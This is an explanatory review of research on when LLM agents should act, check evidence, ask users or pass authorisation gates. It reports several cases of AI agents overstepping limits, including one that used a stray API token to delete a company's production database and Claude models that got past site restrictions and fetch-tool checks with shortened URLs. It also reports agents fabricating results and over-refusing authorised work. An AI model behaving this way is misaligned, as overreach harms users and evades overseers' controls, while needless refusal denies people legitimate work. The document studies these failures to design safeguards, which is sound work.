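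Zheng and colleagues report that the warnings improved the share of tasks completed by 14.69% on average, across four environments and agents built on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B. In one TextWorld comparison with 40 tasks, completion rose from 62.5% to 65.0% with Qwen2.5-14B (one more task) and from 70.0% to 75.0% with Gemma3-27B (two more tasks). Warnings from much less accurate detectors also helped in most cases, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the warning is right.

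### The look-or-ask standard

Many requests take for granted a fact that no parser can test. "Cancel my reservation" presupposes that the user has exactly one reservation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, set out a standard for when an agent may act on such a request. Every claim behind the action must meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
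- **Resolved:** the agent raised the claim with the user as an open question, and the user decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

Formally, let Π(u) be the set of claims that an instruction u relies on, and let σ be the set of possible states of the world that fit what the agent has observed. An action is licensed if every claim φ in Π(u) satisfies

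σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

The first condition is that φ is true in every state the agent has not ruled out. Q contains the claims the agent put to the user, V contains the claims the user decided in the action's favour or authorised, and D contains the claims the agent disclosed in time.

Suppose the user has two reservations. If the search lists both, or lists one and gives a count of two, the claim that there is only one is false, and the agent has to ask which to cancel. If the cancellation can be undone, the agent may instead cancel one and immediately mention the other. A search that returns only the first match doesn't show whether the claim is true, so the agent has to ask even when the user has just one reservation.

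Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models on 16 tasks of this kind. Each task involved an irreversible action, and the prompt stated only the agent's role. They also tested three models that were new in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents acted.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
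| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newer models always opened the second record when the search count included it, and never acted after opening it. Most earlier models opened it in fewer than half of their runs. gpt-oss-120b, an open model, opened it less than 10% of the time at low reasoning effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort. At high effort, it rarely acted when there were two records and almost always acted when there was one.

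When nothing signalled a second record, the newer models acted about as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent must be equally likely to act before asking in both cases if every lookup it may use returns the same results whether one record matches or two. The agent chooses each move from what it has seen so far, so the same observations lead to the same probability of each move.

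The proof also applies to any added check that relies on the same lookups, including a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews the call. Such a check can make the agent more cautious, but the agent will be just as cautious when there is only one record and no reason for concern. Fixing the problem requires new information, which means changing the lookup or asking the user.

Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in a simulated shop, by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person making the request. When the original lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth.

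A lookup that returned both customers reduced these errors, but the agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best lookup withheld both accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. By design, they could not reach the wrong account if the user gave their own address. Anyone else who knows the address could still access the account, so a real shop would also need to verify the user's identity.

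Disclosure worked less well as a safeguard. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible, some models acted more often. Of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those cases.

### Withholding an action that the evidence rules out

An agent may also have the relevant evidence and fail to use it. AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers this problem as well as missing information. It pairs each task with a near-copy that the agent should not carry out, where the agent has to decline explicitly or ask. An agent that acted at random would pass at most 25% of pairs.

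For tasks that change something, the scoring combines a record of tool calls with GPT-5.4's judgement of the agent's final reply. So an agent fails if it sends the payment and then says it declined to. It also fails if it stops without explaining why, since the user cannot tell what went wrong.

The 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, almost level with the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two had different weaknesses. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and correctly held back on 65.4% of those it should not. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5% and 79.0%.

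Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with 28% of pairs correct on average, and a lack of suitable tools was the easiest, at 67%. Models were no more likely to hold back when the action would change something than when the task only required a report. In the categories where the problem appeared during the run, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already shown the agent the problem. In those cases, another lookup would not have supplied anything new, but a check in code could stop the action if it were written to detect the result that ruled the action out.

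### Asking a useful question

Agents still ask too little when only the user has the missing fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compared the plans models wrote when they had to question a person with those they wrote when they were told every hidden fact. Loss, a measure of how far a plan falls short, was 0.03 to 0.26 with all the facts and 0.60 to 0.98 when the models had to ask. For every model, failing to obtain facts added more to the loss than mistakes in solving the problem did.

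In an example from *EA-Bench* (2026), a camping purchase depends on whether to count a friend's conditional promise of sleeping pads. GPT-5.5 did not count it and ordered four pads without asking. The benchmark also found agents asking for information that was already in the task files.

Asking users more questions does not necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of the information tasks with omitted requirements. Across all models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. Users' answers can also be wrong. In one task, an agent asked which year was meant and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024.

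Benchmarks can discourage questions too. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examined BFCL multi-turn, a widely used test of tool calling in which a scripted user delivers fixed lines and the scorer compares the result with one expected sequence. The user cannot answer the agent's questions, and the agent gets no credit for asking them. The paper shows that the benchmark already contains 223 pairs of requests, one that includes a needed fact and one that omits it, which a scorer could use to measure whether the agent acted at the right time.

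### Actions that only improve the evidence

Looking up a record and asking a question are both epistemic actions, a term from cognitive science for actions that inform a later choice without directly advancing the task. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its other side is an epistemic action, while turning one face is a pragmatic action because it changes the puzzle.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to language model agents. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, for example by opening a second reservation. It can transform evidence it already has, such as by sorting a long list of transactions so that a duplicate stands out. It can also probe a system to produce evidence that does not exist yet, as when it builds a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity.

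Each of these has a cost, so the agent needs a way to decide when to stop. A standard rule from decision theory is to choose the epistemic action e that maximises

E[V(I_e)] − c(e)

where I_e is the evidence the agent would have after e, V is the expected value of the decision it would then make, and c(e) is the cost of e. Acting immediately is also an option, with no added evidence and no cost.

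To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that cancelling the right reservation gains 10 points, cancelling the wrong one loses 100, and asking a question that settles the matter loses 1. Asking first yields 10 − 1 = 9 points. Acting immediately yields an average of 10p − 100(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent has the right reservation, so it is better than asking only if p is above about 99.1%. If a mistake were easy to undo and lost only 1 point, the threshold would fall to about 91%.

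The look-or-ask standard is stricter because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second reservation is, so the agent will ask some unnecessary questions. The decision rule avoids them only if the agent's estimate of p is good, and a search that silently returns only the first match can make the wrong reservation look certain to be the right one. That risk is a strong reason to prefer the stricter standard when an action is irreversible, but the decision rule seems more sensible when a choice is easy to reverse.

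### One check, then proceed or hand off

An agent that keeps gathering evidence may never finish. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes bounded verification for cases where the agent cannot confirm the current state, such as when a web page may be out of date or a tool returns an unclear response. The agent runs one limited check. If the check settles the matter, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, it hands the decision to a person and explains what it tried and what it could not confirm. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks the user for it. It also asks if it lacks permission.

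They put these rules in code that runs before each tool call and compared this setup with no rules and with written instructions alone. The test had 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should pause, and 24 safe tasks, in which it had everything it needed. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, then the share of safe tasks it completed.

| Model | No rules | Instructions only | Check in code |
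|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o refuse almost everything, including tasks the user had explicitly confirmed. The check in code did better on both measures for most models, although Llama completed fewer safe tasks with it than without any rules. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

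These figures are weaker evidence for bounded verification itself. Only 24 of the 120 hazardous scenarios involved a state the agent could not confirm, and the table combines them with scenarios where details or permission were missing. The "one check" could also involve several queries, since the software could retry up to five times, half a second apart.

### Preconditions that nobody listed

A common objection to all such checks is that nobody can list every precondition. A payment needs a valid card, enough money, a working bank system and a recipient whose account is still open, and the list has no obvious end. Researchers in classical AI call this the qualification problem, as Wu and Liu (2025) explain in *ProRAC*.

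One response is to have a language model judge whether an action can run. Wu and Liu did this for written planning puzzles. Their method tracks the state after each action and asks the model whether the next action's preconditions hold. On questions about whether actions could run, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 94.9% in one puzzle domain but fell from 97.7% to 92.1% in another. The model used preconditions that people had written for each action, so the method helps apply such a list but still requires one.

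*Contract2Tool* (2026) has a model write the list instead. The model uses evidence about a tool to predict what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A calendar update, for example, requires an event identifier and is high-risk because it changes something outside the agent. This saves labour, but the system translates each prediction into a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot express a precondition the vocabulary has no term for. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team can annotate a limited set of tools by hand, but they expect hundreds of different tools to require subject experts and people with the authority to set policy.

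The objection is correct that a passed check does not prove an action is ready, but an incomplete list of preconditions still prevents the failures it covers. The syntax check, for example, blocks invalid commands without using any information about their purpose. A postcondition test like ToolGate's can reveal some of the preconditions that the list missed, but only after the action has run, which is acceptable for a failed search but too late to prevent a payment to the wrong account.

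## Deciding whether an agent is authorised to act

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

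The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's system, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, including the live data and the backups stored in it.

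PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the database.

Reports differ on which credential the agent used. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a key for Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Abdelwahab, who were directly involved, both describe a Railway token and print the same command, which goes to Railway's own API, so the Amazon version is probably wrong. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab adds that this token covered the whole account and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice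 obvious. Neither limit would have confined the token to managing domains, so Crane's complaint is at least partly right.

Nobody disputes that the agent deleted a production volume without being asked to delete anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action. Looking up the volume first would have shown that it belonged to production, but deleting a staging volume would have been unauthorised too.

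Railway's API checked that the token was valid and then ran the command. The company's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, and Railway has since extended that delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). The agent also had written rules, and the one it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API.

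### Going around a restriction

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by the company's own Claude models on real websites. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In others, it used URL shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have.

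In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a form in which it wrote that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. These are observed examples, so they do not indicate how often Claude behaves this way.

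An agent that treats a restriction only as a technical obstacle can miss evidence about whether it has permission. When a site charges for its data, for example, the owner has not agreed to give the data away, even if a clever request would retrieve it without payment.

An agent may also be able to get around a check. If a harness blocks certain addresses by reading the address in each tool call, a shortened link can hide the real destination, so the check has to follow the link before allowing the call. At Railway, the undo period protected people who used the dashboard but not the agent, which called the API directly. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic took the more drastic step of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This blocks all access to live sites, including legitimate access.

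### An authorisation gate, step by step

An authorisation gate is code that holds a proposed action until it finds permission for that particular action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, built one for agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. Suppose that a user wants flights for two passengers, A and B, at no more than $100 each, and then moves B's flight to Saturday. The gate works like this:

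1. **The proposed action.** The model writes a tool call to book B's new flight. The gate converts the call to a standard form, consisting of one operation and all its arguments.
2. **Its effects.** The gate works out the consequences from trusted data. The Saturday fare is $120, which is $20 over the limit. Other effects are easier to miss. If a passenger pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate, the remaining $152 is lost for good.
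3. **Evidence of permission.** The gate checks whether the user's instructions cover the action and its consequences. Tool results can establish facts, such as a price, but only an authenticated reply from the user can grant permission.
4. **The request.** If permission is missing, the gate shows the user the exact action, its consequences and the scope of the approval. Here the user would see the $120 fare, the $20 excess and the fact that a higher limit would apply only to B.
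5. **One execution.** The approval applies to the version of the action that the user saw. Just before running the call, the gate repeats its checks and uses up a single-use execution allowance.
6. **A fresh check.** If a fact or permission has changed since the first check, the gate withholds the call. If the model changes the arguments, the gate treats the result as a new action.

The gate stores permissions in a graph. Each node holds something the user has authorised, a fact from a trusted source, or a consequence of these. Links record which nodes depend on which. When B's date changes, the gate marks only the nodes that depend on it as outdated, such as B's old flight, so A's booking stays authorised.

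A node can be up to date without being authorised. For each derived node v, avail(v) is 1 if its value is current and 0 otherwise, while auth(v) is 1 if the user has authorised that value. The developer chooses one of three rules for calculating auth(v):

- **Inherit:** auth(v) = avail(v) × Π auth(u)
- **Bounded:** auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × Π auth(u)
- **Confirm:** auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

The product Π is taken over the nodes u on which v's permission depends. The term b(v) is 1 if the value is within a stated limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has explicitly approved the current version. If any factor is zero, the whole result is zero. B's $120 fare is current but exceeds the $100 limit, so b(v) = 0 and the booking is not authorised. The confirm rule applies to the lost $152, because a user who agreed to pay with the certificate may not have realised that they would lose the balance.

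The gate then blocks the action, requests what is missing, or authorises the action. It blocks an action that breaks a business rule, because the user cannot waive the airline's rules. It does not request anything that will follow from another answer. For example, if a missing fact p would settle two later values, and a separate approval q is also missing, the gate requests only p and q. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing at that moment. The next answer may still reveal a new problem, so the proof does not guarantee the shortest conversation.

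### What the gate prevented

The test used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark, with a language model playing the customer. The table compares agents that had only the written policy with agents that also had one of four guards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each attempted every task, making 492 runs per method. A change counted as unsafe if it broke the policy or lacked authorisation.

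| Guard | Runs with an unsafe change | Average success, airline | Average success, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 64.7% | 78.6% |
| AgentSpec | 41 | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| ToolGuard | 43 | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| Progent | 45 | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 8 | 72.7% | 79.0% |

The other guards check rules or privileges when the agent makes a tool call. They prevented many unsafe changes, but ToolGuard and Progent also stopped agents from finishing much of their retail work. The graph mostly avoided this problem. It reduced success only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on retail tasks, from 87.7% to 85.1%.

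Tests with parts of the system removed suggest which parts reduced unsafe changes. On the airline tasks, 49 of 150 runs contained an unsafe change without any guard. A basic check cut this to 19, letting that check request missing facts or permissions cut it to 14, and keeping the record of permissions from one action to the next cut it to 6. The number rose to 18 when the gate asked users to approve the action but not its computed consequences. These counts are small and the differences between neighbouring versions could be partly due to chance, but the overall fall is large.

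A second test, ClosureBench, used fixed rules instead of a live model and changed a permission or a fact between the proposal and the execution. A gate that reused old approvals without checking whether permissions or facts had changed let through unsafe actions in 702 cases, and only 14.3% of the changes it executed were safe. The full graph let through no unsafe actions. This is strong evidence for the final recheck, although the test deliberately contains far more last-minute changes than ordinary work would.

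The gate depends on people describing each tool correctly. If a developer forgets to say that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, the gate will not prompt the user about the backups. The tasks in the customer-service test came from only two well-documented domains, and a coding agent that can run almost any command would be much harder to describe. Two GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers assessed safety in that test, and a person settled their disagreements.

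### Withdrawing permission and resuming work

Users also take permission back. If an agent has prepared four purchase orders and learns that the manager has cancelled the budget for two of them, it should withdraw those two and continue with the others. The agent can resume a suspended order once the cause of the suspension is gone, for example when a supplier renews an expired certificate. Code does this by following the graph's links from whatever changed.

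Without fine-tuning, small models are bad at deciding whether they are authorised to act. Abouzahra (2026) tested them for *Learning When to Withdraw* in the simulated environment from *NAQD Env*, which states every dependency and permission explicitly. Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made at most 6% of the withdrawals they should have made. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples, versions of the 3B model made 46% to 86% of them.

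Some of that improvement came from a broader tendency to withdraw actions, including ones that were still authorised. The test included dependent actions, whose permission ends when a parent permission ends, and independent actions, whose permission does not. In one set of tasks, Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none of the 55 dependent actions and correctly kept 15 of the 18 independent ones. Three versions of the fine-tuned model withdrew 26 to 41 of the dependent actions but kept only 6 to 9 of the independent ones.

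A model trained without cases of alternative support withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid basis. The three versions trained on a richer set, which included such cases, wrongly withdrew at most one. The alternative-support examples probably caused the difference, but this is not proven, because the richer set also differed in other ways and each version came from a single training run.

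Resuming an action was easier. When the three versions with richer training had correctly suspended an action and the cause was then repaired, they resumed it in 101 of 105 cases. Under the environment's rules, a repair cannot restore a permission that someone has revoked. The rule also makes sense for real systems, because an agent cannot tell from a renewed certificate whether the manager wants the order reinstated.

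### Judging when to ask

A gate needs rules, and many requests don't include any. "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" probably covers moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. It less clearly covers deleting it permanently. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how models handle such cases.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses one of four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Many tests count a request for permission and a request for a fact as the same response.

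The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios in which only one feature is meant to change. Twelve pairs vary whether the user requested the action, twelve the stakes, twelve whether the action can be undone, and twelve whether other people will see the result. Three computer science students labelled every scenario. They agreed only moderately, which suggests that the boundary is unclear to people too.

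Ten models judged each scenario five times. Their agreement with the students' majority label ranged from 50.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a three-line rule that looked for keywords, such as words that suggest risk, to show that a method can score well while ignoring what matters. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the changed feature in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a milder version of the same problem. Despite its high agreement, raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act.

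Whether the user had requested the action made the biggest difference. When the request was removed from the instruction, every model's rate of acting fell, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Most of the students, however, still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result hardly mattered. The figures for stakes and reversibility are less reliable, because 13 of the 24 pairs used to test them accidentally changed something else as well.

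The answers also depended on the format of the question. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no options. The share of scenarios in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act shifted by as much as 52.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the largest shift was 4.2 points.

### Asking less when acting

The models' judgements about an action were a poor guide to their behaviour. In another part of the study, models received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

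The drop might be explained by any of several differences: the models no longer saw a proposed action, the response format was different, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a model cannot infer from a high score on a test of judgement that an agent will stop and ask.

Models did far better when the rule was explicit. Pochampally gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite written policies that settled each case. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. These models can therefore follow a rule about permission, and their errors come mostly when they have to infer one.

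Pochampally's policies applied directly to the decision the agent had to make. In the PocketOS case, the agent had rules and still deleted the data, but the rule it quoted mentioned git commands and the agent was calling a hosting service. It would have had to recognise, in the middle of a task about something else, that the rule's purpose applied. A written rule is worth having, but Pochampally's scores are little guide to whether an agent will extend it to an action the rule's author did not foresee.

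The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts on the reply. When a task ended with a question from the model, Pochampally replied with a plain "yes" and let the model continue. The model went on to act in 117 of 120 cases after a simple request for permission, but in only a third of cases after a question about timing, because "yes" does not make clear whether to act now or later. A gate that shows one exact action and asks for approval avoids this confusion.

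### Overreach and excessive blocking

AuthorizationBench (2026), which Pochampally summarises, is the most direct measurement of overreach by agents while they carry out tasks. It has 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Across four models, two reasoning settings and three harnesses, agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary work pressure than under prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Agents that asked the user first overreached less, but this correlation doesn't show that asking reduces overreach, since a more careful agent might both ask more and overreach less.

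Other benchmarks have found the opposite fault. According to Pochampally's summaries, AgentBoundary (2026) found that models are good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refuse authorised ones that look risky. SteerBench-Work (2026) asked models to judge proposed actions and found that they wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

The conflict may arise partly because SteerBench-Work tests models' judgements while AuthorizationBench tests what agents do. DelegationBench found that the same models were more cautious when judging than when acting. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because in DelegationBench's own judgement test, nine of the ten models were more likely to act where the students would have stopped than to stop where the students would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the students would not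 have, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. The choice of scenarios and of who decides the right answer evidently also matters.

One model can easily have both faults. A model that reacts to alarming words will hesitate to "permanently delete" a disposable cache file that the user has told it to delete, and may then "remove" the only copy of a thesis without hesitating. Making the model more cautious in general would reduce the second error but increase the first. A better remedy is to use a gate to give the model information about what the action does and who approved it.

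### Automatic, asked and forbidden actions

Coding tools usually sort actions into classes so that they don't have to ask about every one. According to Crane's description of Cursor's marketing, an agent in Plan Mode can read files freely but must wait for approval before changing anything. Cursor also recommends human approval for privileged operations and advertises guardrails that can stop commands likely to damage a production system. Similarly, the assistant in Railway's dashboard can diagnose a failed deployment, but it stages destructive operations for the user to review. Administrators can also switch off certain actions for ordinary members.

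These classes are simple to explain and fast to apply, but they only help if the code enforces them. In December 2025, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, after an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running, even though the user had typed an instruction not to run anything.

A command's type can also be a poor guide to its risk. Reading usually counts as safe, yet the PocketOS agent gained the power to delete a database by reading a file that contained a token. Keeping such tokens out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion without relying on the model's judgement. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach, and the access expires after a short time. An agent could still do harm within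 a project the user has opened to it.

### Approval fatigue

Every approval request takes some of the user's attention, and people who receive many requests tend to start approving them without reading. This approval fatigue limits how much protection a gate can offer, because an approval given without thought is poor evidence of permission.

At the rates measured in DelegationBench, most of an agent's requests for approval could be unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Terra held back in 22.0% of the cases where the students would have acted, and in 56.2% of those where they would not. Suppose an agent with those rates considers 100 actions in a day, and the user would want to be consulted about 5 of them. It would stop about 21 times for actions the user was happy with and about 3 times for actions that needed approval, so seven stops in eight would be unnecessary. The scenarios were not a sample of real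 work, so the true proportion could be quite different, but the imbalance will persist wherever most actions are harmless.

Suppose a gate asks the user to approve a share s of unauthorised actions, and the user properly considers a share a of the requests. The gate then stops at most s × a of the unauthorised actions. To use invented numbers, a gate that asks about every action stops at most 50% of unauthorised actions if the user properly considers half the requests. A gate that makes fewer requests, and asks about only 80% of unauthorised actions, stops up to 72% if the user properly considers 90% of the requests. The example shows only that asking more often can make an agent less safe if it reduces the user's attention enough.

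ClosureBench provides some data on the harm from redundant questions. It limited how many missing items the user would supply before the task had to end. The table shows the share of cases that ended successfully and without an unsafe change.

| What the gate asked for | Up to 4 answers | Up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| All permissions again, from scratch | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Everything currently missing | 69.4% | 91.7% |
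| Only the smallest necessary set | 91.7% | 100% |

All three gates avoided unsafe changes, so they differ only on legitimate tasks that needed more answers than were available. Grouping approvals also helps because it requires fewer answers. A user can approve one flight for two passengers in a single reply, as long as that reply does not also approve a seat that only one of them chose.

The user in ClosureBench follows fixed rules and does not become less careful after many requests. The test therefore measures how many questions a gate can eliminate, but not how much more carefully a real person would read the rest. Crane proposes making approval harder for the most dangerous actions, for example by having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that the agent cannot complete the step itself. This is reasonable for deleting a production database, which should be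 rare, but people who had to do it for every file edit would probably soon type the names without reading them.

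## Where errors start and how often agents correct them

Checks and authorisation gates stop some wrong actions, but not all. When a wrong action runs, the agent can correct the error only if something in the run contradicts it, the agent recognises the contradiction, and the agent removes the error from both the environment and its own context.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) includes a run in which an agent noticed and corrected its own error. A user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 yuan. The agent requested the conversion to dollars and set the limit in the same step, so it entered 20,000 before it had the converted figure. The tools then returned a converted value of $2,857.14 and a stored limit of 20,000. The agent realised that it had entered the amount in yuan instead of dollars and reset the limit.

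### From the first error to the first symptom

Many errors take much longer to surface. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They collected 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people made the final decisions.

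The researchers marked three moments in each of the 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error, which determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took to mean that it had worked. But the agent was still outside the repository, and it built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository.

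The medians overstate how long agents usually had to correct an error. Measured within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in is based on what these agents did, so a better agent might still have recovered after it.

The most common cause of a decisive error, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This is the missing-fact kind of action-readiness error. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". Its next command created the directory without sudo and then, only if that succeeded, called sudo for another job. The same message came back, which meant that the directory now existed,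 but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built everything somewhere else.

Another model watching the run would also have missed most of these failures. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run had already locked in. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it missed most of the locked-in runs. It found 18.2% of them when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Some errors can't be detected without the requirements. For example, a file in the wrong format looks normal to an observer who doesn't know which format the user wanted.

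### Evidence that agents do not use

Wang and colleagues, who traced the renamed account in the Nova Pro run, also studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. It then recorded any evidence that this was a mistake and how the agents responded to that evidence.

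In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting the result of a search it had never made.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error was available before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of these it was available when the error first occurred. In 88% of the 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

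These figures depend on Claude's judgement, and no person has yet checked a sample of its labels. Human annotators had separately marked a decisive step in the Who&When runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases, which gives some support for where it placed the faults. The runs involved answering questions and writing programs in isolated test environments (sandboxes), so they provide no evidence about errors that damage outside systems.

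*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) partly explains how agents can ignore new observations. It examined 100 cases in which agents trained on ALFWorld's household tasks did so. The agents had no strong belief about the relevant fact before they acted, but they held a strong, incorrect one after acting and before receiving the result. The observation then moved that belief only slightly towards the truth, which the paper calls belief inertia. Because the paper selected cases of neglect, it cannot show how common the problem is.

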